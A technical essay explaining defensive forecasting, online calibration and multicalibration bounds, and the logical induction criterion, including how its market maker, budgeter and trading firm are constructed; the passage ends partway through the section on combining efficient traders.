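Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability, now called game-theoretic probability, on a repeated game. A trader starts with a capital of 1 dollar, and each round n has three steps:

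1. The predictor announces a price pₙ for a share in the event.
2. The trader buys sₙ shares, where a negative number is a sale.
3. The event happens (yₙ = 1) or doesn't (yₙ = 0), and the trader's capital changes by sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

The trader may never make a bet that could take its capital below zero. The predictor succeeds if the trader's capital stays below some fixed limit.

Under this rule, a trader can profit from the predictor that keeps quoting 0.9 for rain where it rains one day in ten. Suppose the trader sells one share each morning for every two dollars it has. A dry day multiplies its capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, and a wet day multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. After nine dry days and one wet one, the trader has about 27 times its starting capital and has never risked bankruptcy.

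In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer treat the trader's capital as a measure of how badly the predictor has done. If the prices are the true probabilities, a trader who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C dollars, so the chance of reaching 27 dollars is less than 4%. Conversely, if the forecasts give some pattern of outcomes a probability below ε, some betting strategy turns 1 dollar into more than 1/ε dollars whenever that pattern occurs. Any statistical test of the forecasts therefore has an equivalent betting strategy.

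### Finding a price that leaves no profit

In 2005 Vovk and colleagues used this equivalence to make forecasts, a method they called defensive forecasting. The trader now announces its stake as a function S(p) of the price before the predictor chooses p. If S is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the predictor can always prevent a gain:

1. If S(p) = 0 at some price, the predictor quotes that price, and no trade takes place.
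2. If S(p) is positive at every price, the predictor quotes 1. The trader pays a dollar for each share and can't get back more than that.
3. If S(p) is negative at every price, the predictor quotes 0. The trader gives shares away and can't profit.

A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so one of these cases always applies. The trader's capital never increases, even if an adversary sees the price before choosing the outcome.

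The same method works against several traders at once if the predictor adds up their stakes. Suppose one trader stakes 2(0.7 − p) and another stakes 0.4 − p. The total, 1.8 − 3p, is zero at a price of 0.6. The first trader then buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. If the event happens, the first gains 8 cents and the second loses 8. If it doesn't, the first loses 12 cents and the second gains 12.

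The price is an average of the traders' opinions, with twice as much weight on the first trader's. If these weights are the traders' capital in dollars, they change with the outcome of each bet. If the event happens, the traders have $2.08 and $0.92, and the next price is 0.608, assuming their opinions stay the same. If it doesn't, they have $1.88 and $1.12, and the next price is 0.588.

Because the traders' combined capital never grows and none of them can go into debt, no trader can have more than their combined starting capital. The predictor can even defend itself against an endless list of traders by treating the first as if it had 50 cents, the second 25 cents, and so on. To find the price, Vovk and colleagues repeatedly halved the range from 0 to 1, each time keeping the half in which the total stake changed sign. Ten halvings located the price to within a thousandth.

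A predictor can avoid losing to a short list of traders and still forecast very poorly. Suppose it sets a daily price for a bet on rain, where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the only trader stakes the running total of past outcomes minus past prices. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the predictor can keep this trader from profiting by starting at 0 and then using yesterday's outcome as today's price. After T days, its average price is within 1/T of the actual frequency of rain. But if wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, every forecast is as wrong as possible.

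### Calibration as protection against one class of traders

A predictor is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it quotes 0.3, and likewise for every other price. We can achieve this by defending against traders who each bet only when the price is in a narrow band. For the trader whose band is around 0.3, let I(p) be 1 for prices very close to 0.3 and fall continuously to 0 a little further away. This trader buys εI(p) shares for each dollar of its capital, where ε is at most 0.5, so each round multiplies its capital by 1 + εI(p)(y − p).

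Suppose its capital never exceeds C times the starting amount. Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² for t between −0.5 and 0.5, we get

(1/N) Σ I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ (ln C)/(εN) + ε,

where N = Σ I(pᵢ) is roughly the number of days with a price near 0.3. The left side is the average amount by which outcomes exceeded prices on those days. A second specialist who sells instead of buying gives the same limit in the other direction.

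With 20 bands there are 40 specialists. If they share the starting capital equally, none can grow its share to more than 40 times its starting size. For ε = 0.05 and N = 1,500, the bound is 0.049 + 0.05, so the frequency of rain is within about 10 percentage points of the average price. Smaller stakes give a tighter bound but need more days.

Vovk and colleagues tested a simplified version of this predictor on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which are roughly the past frequency of ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, though the rise slowed around 0.5.

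### Why a jump in the stake requires randomisation

Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. In 1985, the statistician Philip Dawid described an adversary who makes the event happen exactly when the price is below 0.5. Against this adversary, the trader gains at least 50 cents every round, however the predictor calculates its prices. Therefore, no deterministic predictor can be exactly calibrated on every sequence.

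Against the same adversary, a defensive forecaster's prices approach 0.5. Vovk and colleagues point out that a bettor whose stakes vary continuously with the price can't separate prices just below 0.5 from prices just above it, and neither can an observer who reads the prices with limited precision. Only someone who can make that distinction exactly can detect the miscalibration.

To protect itself from traders who can, the predictor has to choose its price partly at random, and the adversary has to fix the outcome before seeing which price was chosen. Suppose the predictor quotes 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, and the trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one. The trader gains y − 0.49 in the first case and 0.51 − y in the second, an average of 1 cent whether or not the event happens. With prices of 0.499 and 0.501, the average gain falls to a tenth of a cent. If the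 predictor narrows the gap quickly enough from round to round, the trader's total expected gain stays bounded.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) proves that this works against any stake, however many jumps it has. The proof replaces the trader's stake at each price with a weighted average of its stakes at nearby prices. This average varies continuously with the price, so the predictor can find a safe price for it. The predictor then draws its actual price at random from the nearby prices, using the same weights. For a yes-or-no event, two possible prices are enough, and they can be as close together as we like. A trader can still get rich if the draws are unlucky, but someone betting against the random number generator would then get rich too.

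### How fast the error shrinks

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised predictor can become calibrated on any sequence. For each price the predictor has used, we find the difference between the number of times the event happened in the rounds with that price and the number the price implied. The predictor's error after T rounds is the sum of the sizes of these differences. Their method keeps the expected error to the order of T^(2/3).

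*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains this rate with a predictor that knows the true chance of rain each day and rounds it to one of m prices. Over T rounds, rounding adds a total error of up to about T/m. If the predictor uses each price T/m times, the number of wet days at that price differs from its expected value by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over all m prices. The two errors balance when m is T^(1/3). For a million rounds, that is 100 prices and a total of about 10,000 for each kind of error, or 0.01 per round. By the minimax theorem, some randomised predictor achieves the same rate without knowing the chances.

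A predictor can do better by not always quoting the nearest price. If it has rained too often on days priced at 0.40, quoting 0.40 on a day when the chance is only 0.38 helps bring the frequency of rain at that price closer to 0.40. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, studied such corrections through a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus there, after erasing any minuses to its left or pluses to its right. Each remaining sign corresponds to an error that the predictor hasn't cancelled. A strategy that leaves few signs gave the first improvement on the exponent 2/3, by an unspecified amount. They also proved that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389.

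The minimax step in that proof doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) does. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the error after a million rounds by only about 5%.

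This error measure is very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If it rains on exactly half the days, quoting 0.5 every day gives an error of zero. But if we shift each forecast by a different tiny amount, every price occurs only once, and the error jumps to about T/2. Smooth calibration error avoids this problem. It is the most a trader could have won with a fixed rule that stakes at most one share and changes the stake by at most a hundredth of a share when the price moves by 1 cent.

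Defensive forecasting keeps this error to the order of √T without randomising. To see why, take a finite list of continuous staking rules f₁, …, fₖ, and let Eⱼ be the total profit so far from rule j. The predictor defends itself against a trader who stakes E₁f₁(p) + … + Eₖfₖ(p). After the next round, the sum of the squared profits is

ΣEⱼ² + 2(y − p)ΣEⱼfⱼ(p) + (y − p)²Σfⱼ(p)².

The middle term is twice this trader's gain, so the defensive price keeps it at or below zero. If Σfⱼ(p)² never exceeds M², the sum of squares grows by at most M² a round, and after T rounds no rule has made more than M√T. With M = 1, the limit is 100 dollars over 10,000 rounds, an average of 1 cent a round. Perdomo and Recht extend the argument to the infinitely many rules in the definition of smooth calibration.

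Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that no predictor can improve on √T by more than a constant factor. Tossing a fair coin is not enough to force such an error, because after too many heads the predictor can balance its record by quoting a probability p slightly above 0.5. A trader can exploit this by selling p − 0.5 shares, but gains only about (p − 0.5)² a round.

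Ji and Gu's adversary instead makes heads more likely when outcomes have exceeded prices, and less likely when they have fallen short. After too many heads, the chance of heads is therefore above 0.5, and the predictor must quote an even higher price to balance its record. The same trader then sells more shares and earns more. If the predictor lets the imbalance reach √T/3, the adversary repeats one outcome for the rest of the game so that the predictor can never reduce it. Either way, the expected error is at least 0.058√T.

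### Traders with more information

Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. Forecasting a 0.5 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 1 in the first half and 0 in the second.

A trader who sees more than the price can exploit forecasts that are calibrated overall. Suppose a predictor quotes 0.3 for rain every day in both a coastal town, where it rains one day in two, and an inland town, where it rains one day in ten. Its forecasts are calibrated across the two towns together, but a trader who buys only shares for the coastal town gains an average of 20 cents a share. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list, such as coastal towns, winter days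 and coastal towns in winter.

In the online game, known methods keep the worst group's error to about T^(2/3), a bound that grows only slowly with the number of groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that no predictor can do better, up to logarithmic factors, if the groups may depend on the price. In the proof, the predictor is told the true chance of rain each day, and there are three groups: days when the price is well above that chance, days when it is well below, and all other days. If the predictor quotes 0.40 when the true chance is 0.38 to offset an old error, and that gap is large enough to put the day in the first group, it creates a new error there. A predictor that stays close to the true chances is left with the errors due to luck. Multicalibration of this kind is therefore strictly harder than ordinary calibration.

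*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trader with a distinguisher, a procedure for telling real outcomes from simulated ones. Its input is a person's details and an outcome, which is either what happened to that person or a random draw using the predictor's probability. The predictor passes if no distinguisher in a given class accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. Stricter versions also give the distinguisher access to the predictor.

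This is a betting test in another form. Let f(1) be the probability that the distinguisher accepts when the outcome is 1, and f(0) the probability when it is 0. The distinguisher accepts a simulated outcome with probability f(0) + p(f(1) − f(0)) and a real outcome y with probability f(0) + y(f(1) − f(0)). Subtracting the first from the second gives (f(1) − f(0))(y − p), which is the gain of a trader who stakes f(1) − f(0). Perdomo and Recht use this identity to show that defensive forecasts can pass any finite list of such tests with an average error of order 1/√T, if the stakes are continuous in the price.

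### Models that describe only part of the world

Some patterns concern only part of what a predictor observes. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no pattern that the predictor could learn. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents such a pattern by the set of all probability distributions that fit it, and calls a convex set of this kind an incomplete model. Another such pattern comes from a sensor with readings 0, 1 and 2 that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time, so that each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the sensor is measuring.

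Kosoy's predictor quotes a probability distribution over the whole infinite future. If this distribution lies outside an incomplete model, a flat boundary separates the two, as in the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem. The boundary gives a bet with a positive expected profit if the model is correct. Kosoy assigns traders to each model to make these bets, then uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some forecast leaves the traders with no combined profit. Each trader can therefore win only a limited amount. In the repeating sequence, a trader who buys "the next bit will repeat" at 0.8 gains 20 cents each time, so the price can't stay at 0.8 forever.

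For any countable list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions, the forecasts converge with probability 1 to every correct model on the list. This holds even if an adversary controls everything the model leaves open. But Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation the forecasts need, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) bounds the expected total squared error for a narrower class of models, which set computable upper and lower limits on probabilities.

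### Related statements and bets that never settle

Calibration on each series of events doesn't make the prices consistent with each other. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A predictor quotes 0.5 for "rain" every day, but for "no rain" it quotes 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. Both series are perfectly calibrated. But a trader can sell both shares for $1.50 on dry days and buy both for 50 cents on wet days, for a certain profit of 50 cents a day.

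The predictor can avoid this by pricing the statements together. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to outcomes that are lists of numbers, with the forecast restricted to the convex hull of the possible outcomes. For a list of statements, the points in this hull are the coherent prices. But the predictor must then know which combinations of truth values are possible, and a reasoner with limited computation often can't work that out.

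The game also requires each outcome to be revealed before the next round, because the outcome is used to update the trader's capital. While a share in an unproven conjecture is unsettled, we can't calculate how much the trader has won or tell whether its next bet risks bankruptcy.

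## The logical induction criterion

The logical induction criterion extends the betting game to bets that may never settle. It requires that no trader with polynomial computing time and limited risk can make an unlimited profit (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

Formally, a market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The technical content is in the definitions of "market", "deductive process", "efficiently computable trader" and "exploits".

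### Markets and deductive processes

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, one for each day, so Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

Daily prices distinguish what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count before they can say whether a written-out sum of sixteen ones is even. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, where the reasoner fills in one column a day and can correct earlier guesses in later columns.

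A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The market should price sentences sensibly before the process reaches them. Levine suggests that, while the search for a proof continues, an AI agent facing an unfamiliar program could use such prices to estimate whether the program will cooperate.

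On day n, the criterion uses only worlds that make everything in Dₙ true and give "and", "or" and "not" their usual meanings. It treats "1 + 1 = 2", or any statement beginning "for every x", as a unit with no internal structure, so a world can make "1 + 1 = 2" false until that theorem appears in Dₙ. This notion of consistency is weak, but a computer can check it for any finite list of sentences, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is consistent with the axioms of arithmetic.

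Each new theorem eliminates the worlds that contradict it. If the process eventually releases everything the axioms prove, the worlds that are never eliminated are exactly those consistent with the axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so that statement is true in some of the remaining worlds and false in others.

The criterion is only useful if the deductive process never contradicts itself. A contradiction would eliminate every world, leaving none in which to value a trader's holdings. No trader's net worth could then grow without limit, so every market would satisfy the criterion.

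### Trading strategies

A trader submits a strategy each day. The strategy lists some sentences and gives a rule for each, which turns the prices up to and including that day's into a number of shares to buy or sell. If the rules produce ξ₁, …, ξₖ shares of φ₁, …, φₖ, the trade is

Tₙ = ξ₁(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

We find its value in a world by calculating the gain from this book as before. Every trade is worth zero at the prices on the day it is made.

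In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The net cost is $2.47. Once the deductive process has output "1 + 1 = 2", the trader is ahead by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false.

The trading rules can combine prices and rational constants using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x). This is enough to detect many kinds of mispricing. For example, one trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it trades a tenth of a share of each and gains 1 cent in every world. If the prices stayed 10 cents apart,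 it would gain 1 cent a day forever.

Every rule built this way is continuous in the prices. The criterion needs this restriction because sentences can refer to their own prices. For each day n, Gödel's method of self-reference provides a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 50 cents. χ has the same effect as Dawid's adversary, so a trader who could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise would gain at least 50 cents at any price.

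The trader could wait for the process to settle each bet before making the next, so it would never have more than 50 cents at risk. It would exploit every possible market, so no market could satisfy a criterion that allowed this trader.

Now suppose the trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less, sells a full share at 51 cents or more, and changes its stake steadily in between. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the market can quote that price and lose nothing. At 49.99 cents it buys only a hundredth of a share, and gains about half a cent if χ is true. Defensive forecasting also requires the trader's stake to vary continuously with the price. This restriction is mild because the trader can make its response steeper every day, as long as it never jumps.

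### Efficient traders

An efficient trader's program receives the day number n and must write out that day's strategy in time polynomial in n. The degree of the polynomial can differ between traders, with no maximum. The limit doesn't include the time spent computing the market's prices, so a trader can respond to prices that took much longer to compute than its own limit allows.

For any single mathematical fact, there is an efficient trader with that fact built into its program. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, one such trader buys shares in that fact every day, so the market can't price them at 10 cents forever. The time limit matters for infinite sequences of questions, such as a bet on each day n about digit number 2ⁿ of π. No finite list of stored digits covers all these bets, and without a shortcut, calculating the digits eventually takes longer than any fixed power of n.

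Polynomial time is partly a convenient choice, because combining polynomial-time procedures usually gives another one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that this choice isn't crucial to the definition. A limit proportional to n² would produce a less capable market that takes less time to run, and a looser limit would produce a more capable one that takes longer.

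### Exploitation

A trader's net worth after n days, in a world W, is the value of all its trades so far:

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world not yet ruled out by day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process releases the theorem on day 10.

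| Day | Paid so far | Net worth if "1 + 1 = 2" is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | No such world remains | 5.00 |
| 100 | 50.00 | No such world remains | 50.00 |

The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and eventually exceeds any amount. If the process never settled the statement, both columns would keep growing, and buying a share every day would be a gamble with no limit on the loss.

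The lower limit also excludes traders who try to recover their losses by doubling their stakes. At even odds, someone who first bets a dollar and doubles the stake after each loss will be a dollar ahead after the first win. But ten losses in a row would leave them down $1,023, and a longer streak would cost them more.

The criterion allows traders limited gains because a computable market can't prevent them all. No algorithm can price every arithmetical statement coherently, so a computable market always misprices something, and some trader will be hard-coded with bets that profit from the error. The criterion requires the market to keep that trader from repeating the profit indefinitely.

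A trader can exploit a market even if none of the trader's shares ever pays out. In the earlier example, the trader buys ten shares each of the undecidable sentences φ and ψ, at 20 and 30 cents a share. Once the process has released "φ or ψ", these holdings show a profit of at least 5 dollars. If the market keeps quoting the same prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase every day. If the criterion counted only settled bets, the market could quote these inconsistent prices forever without being exploited by these trades, because neither share would ever pay out.

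The gain doesn't have to be certain, either. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence converges to zero. A trader can buy one share when the price reaches 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total. Worlds in which the sentence is true always remain possible, and in those worlds the trader's net worth grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't let the price of such a sentence converge to zero.

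### Comparison with the classical standard

| | Classical standard | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | One list of prices | An infinite sequence of daily prices |
| Traders | Anyone | Those who can compute their strategies in polynomial time |
| Response to prices | Unrestricted | Continuous |
| Worlds used to value bets | All logically possible worlds | Worlds still open on each day |
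| Exploitation | A certain gain of any size | An unlimited possible gain with a limited possible loss |

Because the criterion applies to an infinite sequence of prices, it places no restriction on prices over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it satisfies the criterion. When each day's prices are a finite list, we can turn a trader that exploits the altered market into one that exploits the original by building the altered prices into its program. After the last altered day, the new trader makes the same trades as the old one, and the earlier trades change its net worth by only a limited amount.

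A logical inductor could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at 10 cents for a million years before correcting itself. No finite record of its prices could prove whether it was a logical inductor. The criterion also sets no common limit on the inductor's losses to different traders. If an efficient trader's losses are bounded, its gains must be too, but the bound on gains may be a dollar for one trader and a billion dollars for another.

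Garrabrant and colleagues describe the logical induction criterion as a weakening of the classical one. It is weaker in most respects, but prices can be coherent every day and still fail it. A market that always prices an undecidable sentence at 0 can be coherent, but a trader can take a free share every day, with no possible loss and no limit on the possible gain. Shimony's rule against semi-Dutch books forbids a price of 0 here for the same reason.

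### Whether it is the right criterion

The main argument for the criterion is that it implies many properties that philosophers and logicians have wanted from a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues prove versions of these properties, including calibration and coherence in the limit, from the criterion alone.

However, the criterion doesn't single out one correct set of prices. Two logical inductors can disagree about the same statements, and *the set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that even their average may fail the criterion. The example uses sentences like χ, each true exactly when a first market prices it below 50 cents on a particular day. The first market learns to price them near 50 cents. A second market, designed to withstand traders with much more computing time, must learn whether each sentence is true, because those traders can calculate the first market's price.

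The average of the two markets then prices the true sentences at about 75 cents and the false ones at about 25. A trader can gain about 25 cents per trade by buying the sentences with the higher price and selling those with the lower price. This takes no difficult calculation, because the trader can tell from the average price which sentences are true.

A more serious objection is that the criterion may be too strict. The prices of a logical inductor converge to coherent limits. An efficient trader could exploit a market that quoted these limits every day from the start, even though we might expect them to be the ideal that the logical inductor is approaching. No program can compute the limits, so this would not be a market in the formal sense, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices.

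A trader can exploit a market that uses the limiting prices every day, because those prices give 0 to every statement that the axioms refute, including those the deductive process hasn't refuted yet. On day n, the trader picks a false equation that is too long for the process to have refuted, such as one stating that n + 2 ones sum to 1, and buys n shares at a price of 0. The trader can't lose money, and the shares are worth n dollars in some world that the process hasn't yet ruled out. The same trader could exploit a market that priced every mathematical statement correctly from the start.

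We could block this trader by valuing holdings only in worlds that the axioms never rule out, but the argument in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* would still work. Suppose the language contains infinitely many statements that appear nowhere in the axioms, like the results of hidden coin tosses. There are 2ᵐ possible sequences for the first m tosses, and exactly one is correct. Coherent prices for these sequences sum to 1, so the lowest price is at most 1/2ᵐ.

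The trader works through the sequences one a day, starting with those of length 1, then length 2, and so on. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and spends up to a dollar on the next sequence. Prices never change, so it always recovers what it paid and never has more than a dollar at risk. There are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 tosses, so when the trader reaches the cheapest of them, its dollar buys at least that many shares. The trader's best-case value keeps growing as the sequences get longer.

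This trader must still obey the continuity rule. A dollar buys 1/p shares at price p, and this number grows without bound as p approaches zero. The trader can avoid the problem by buying 2n/max(1, 2np) shares on day n. This never costs more than a dollar, and still gives at least 2ᵐ shares when the trader reaches the cheapest sequence of m tosses.

Arithmetic contains suitable undecidable statements even without the coin tosses. The original argument used statements about the consistency of axiom systems. A commenter pointed out that some of these imply others, which rules out some combinations of truth values, and suggested using self-referential sentences instead. A simpler repair keeps the consistency statements. If m of them form a chain in which each implies the one before, m + 1 combinations remain possible, and the cheapest costs at most 1/(m + 1). The trader's best case then grows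 more slowly, but still without limit.

Fixed incoherent prices also fail the criterion, because a trader can repeat the same Dutch book every day once the deductive process has released the theorems that expose it. No fixed list of prices can therefore satisfy the criterion for Peano arithmetic. A logical inductor avoids this exploitation because its prices keep changing. The trader may have to sell the previous day's shares for less than it paid, and these losses can accumulate without limit.

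*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* concludes that the criterion restricts how prices approach their limit and is too strict about the limit itself. It suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation:

1. The worlds in which the trader's net worth is unlimited must together have positive probability, under some suitable distribution over worlds. The coin-toss trader wins only by following ever cheaper sequences, whose probability shrinks to zero.
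2. In some world, the trader's net worth must grow towards infinity and stay high. The coin-toss trader is a dollar down on most days and only occasionally holds the right sequence.

The commenter argued that the second change wouldn't protect constant prices. A trader could choose sentences φ₁, φ₂, … so that the price of "φ₁ and … and φₙ" is at most 1/2ⁿ, and spend 1/2ⁿ dollars on each of these conjunctions. The total cost is at most a dollar, but the trader gets at least one share from each purchase. If all the sentences are true, the trader's net worth grows without bound. The trader would have to choose the sentences using continuous rules, and the commenter only sketched how to do this.

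Another reply is that weakening the criterion may make no practical difference. A general method for producing prices should satisfy the criterion for every deductive process, a stronger condition known as the universal version. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct meets this condition. According to this reply, some weaker criterion permits constant prices, but any method that satisfies it for every deductive process also satisfies the original criterion for every process. If so, the weaker criterion would admit new price lists only if someone tailored them to a particular process, using knowledge of what that process will eventually prove.

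One reason to expect such a result is that a general method has access only to what the process has released so far. It can't safely price an unrefuted sentence at 0, because another process with the same record might release that sentence the next day. But neither the claim nor the exact definition of the weaker criterion has been published. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on the proof, which may need further technical conditions. The name can cause confusion, because *universal inductors* uses it for a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits.

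## How a logical inductor is computed, and at what cost

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates a market that every efficient trader eventually joins, and each day it sets prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing. The algorithm works for any deductive process, but it is far too slow to use.

### Finding prices that defeat one trader

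The market maker is the part of the algorithm that sets prices, which it chooses to prevent a single trader from exploiting them. As in defensive forecasting, it receives the trader's strategy for the day before it chooses prices. With one event, it only has to find a price where the trader's stake crosses zero. With several sentences, the trader's stake in one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the market maker has to find all the prices together.

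Garrabrant and colleagues show that suitable prices exist by using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube. If the trader orders ξ shares of φ at these prices, the function changes the price of φ to

P(φ) + ξ, or to 0 or 1 if the result would fall outside that range.

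Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the function is used only to find prices that it leaves unchanged. If the trader buys φ at those prices, the price of φ must already be 1, because otherwise the function would raise it. Likewise, if the trader sells φ, its price must be 0. As in the one-event game, neither trade can make a profit in any world.

The exact solution may include irrational prices. For example, a trader who orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p orders zero shares only when p = √½, which is irrational. The market maker therefore tries finite lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the trade on day n gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. Some list must pass, because small changes in prices change the trader's orders only slightly. Each check takes finite time, because only the truth values of the sentences in the order matter.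 By the end of any day, the trader has gained less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total.

Any sentence that the trader doesn't buy or sell gets a price of 0, so even "1 + 1 = 2" may have that price early in the process.

### A toy market

Suppose a market prices only A and "not A", at a and b. An arbitrageur buys 1 − a − b shares of both, and so sells both when the prices sum to more than 1. An optimist about A buys 0.8 − a shares of A. The market maker treats the two as one trader and looks for prices at which their combined orders are zero:

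- for A: (1 − a − b) + (0.8 − a) = 0
- for "not A": 1 − a − b = 0

The second equation makes the prices sum to 1, and the first then gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Neither trader buys or sells at these prices. The optimist determines the price of A, and the arbitrageur makes the price of "not A" consistent with it.

Repeatedly applying Brouwer's function doesn't find this solution. If we start at 0.5 and 0.5, the prices move to 0.8 and 0.5, then to 0.5 and 0.2, then to 1 and 0.5. After a few more rounds, both prices alternate together between 0 and 1 forever. With smaller adjustments the prices would converge in this market, but not necessarily in every market, so the algorithm searches for a solution instead.

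If we add a pessimist who buys 0.5 − b shares of "not A", the combined orders are zero at a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, which sum to 1.1. The three traders' individual orders are no longer all zero at these prices, but they cancel out.

| | Order | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Sells 0.1 of each | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Optimist | Buys 0.1 of A | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Pessimist | Buys 0.1 of "not A" | −0.04 | 0.06 |
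| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arbitrageur takes a cent a day from the other two traders, whether or not A is true. The market maker allows this because the three traders together gain nothing. If this continued forever, the arbitrageur would exploit the market, so the algorithm also has to limit how much the other two can lose.

### Keeping losses within a budget

The budgeter rewrites a trader's strategy so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any world that is still open. Before each trade, it computes the money the trader has left in each open world W, which is b plus the trader's net worth there, and compares it with L(W), the amount the day's order would lose in W. If L(W) exceeds the money left in W for at least one open world, the budgeter shrinks the whole order until the trader can cover the loss in all of them.

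Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 buys one share of an unsettled sentence at 40 cents every day. After two days it could be down 80 cents, which leaves only 20 cents for the third day, so the budgeter halves that day's order. Without the budgeter, the trader could be down $1.20 after the third day. Because this exceeds the budget, the budgeter blocks all its trades from the fourth day on, even if the sentence later turns out to be true.

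If the deductive process had released the sentence on the third day, the trader would have had no loss in any open world, and the budgeter would have left its trades unchanged. Theorems affect prices through the budgeter, since the market maker doesn't use the deductive process and guards against every assignment of truth values, including one that makes both A and "not A" true. Traders that bet against theorems run out of money, which leaves those that anticipate theorems in the market.

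In the toy market, the optimist could lose 7 cents a day. If its budget is 1 dollar and A remains unsettled, it runs out of money after about two weeks. The arbitrageur and the pessimist then agree on prices of 0.5 and 0.5, and the arbitrageur has nothing more to gain.

The budgeter does not change the orders of a trader whose possible losses always stay below b. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its strategy unchanged. The rewritten orders remain continuous in the day's prices, which the market maker requires.

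### Combining every efficient trader

The trading firm combines all the efficient traders into one, so it needs a list of them. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will always finish in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead list every pair of a program and a polynomial. This list includes every efficient trader. To use a pair on day n, the firm runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in time, the firm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing.

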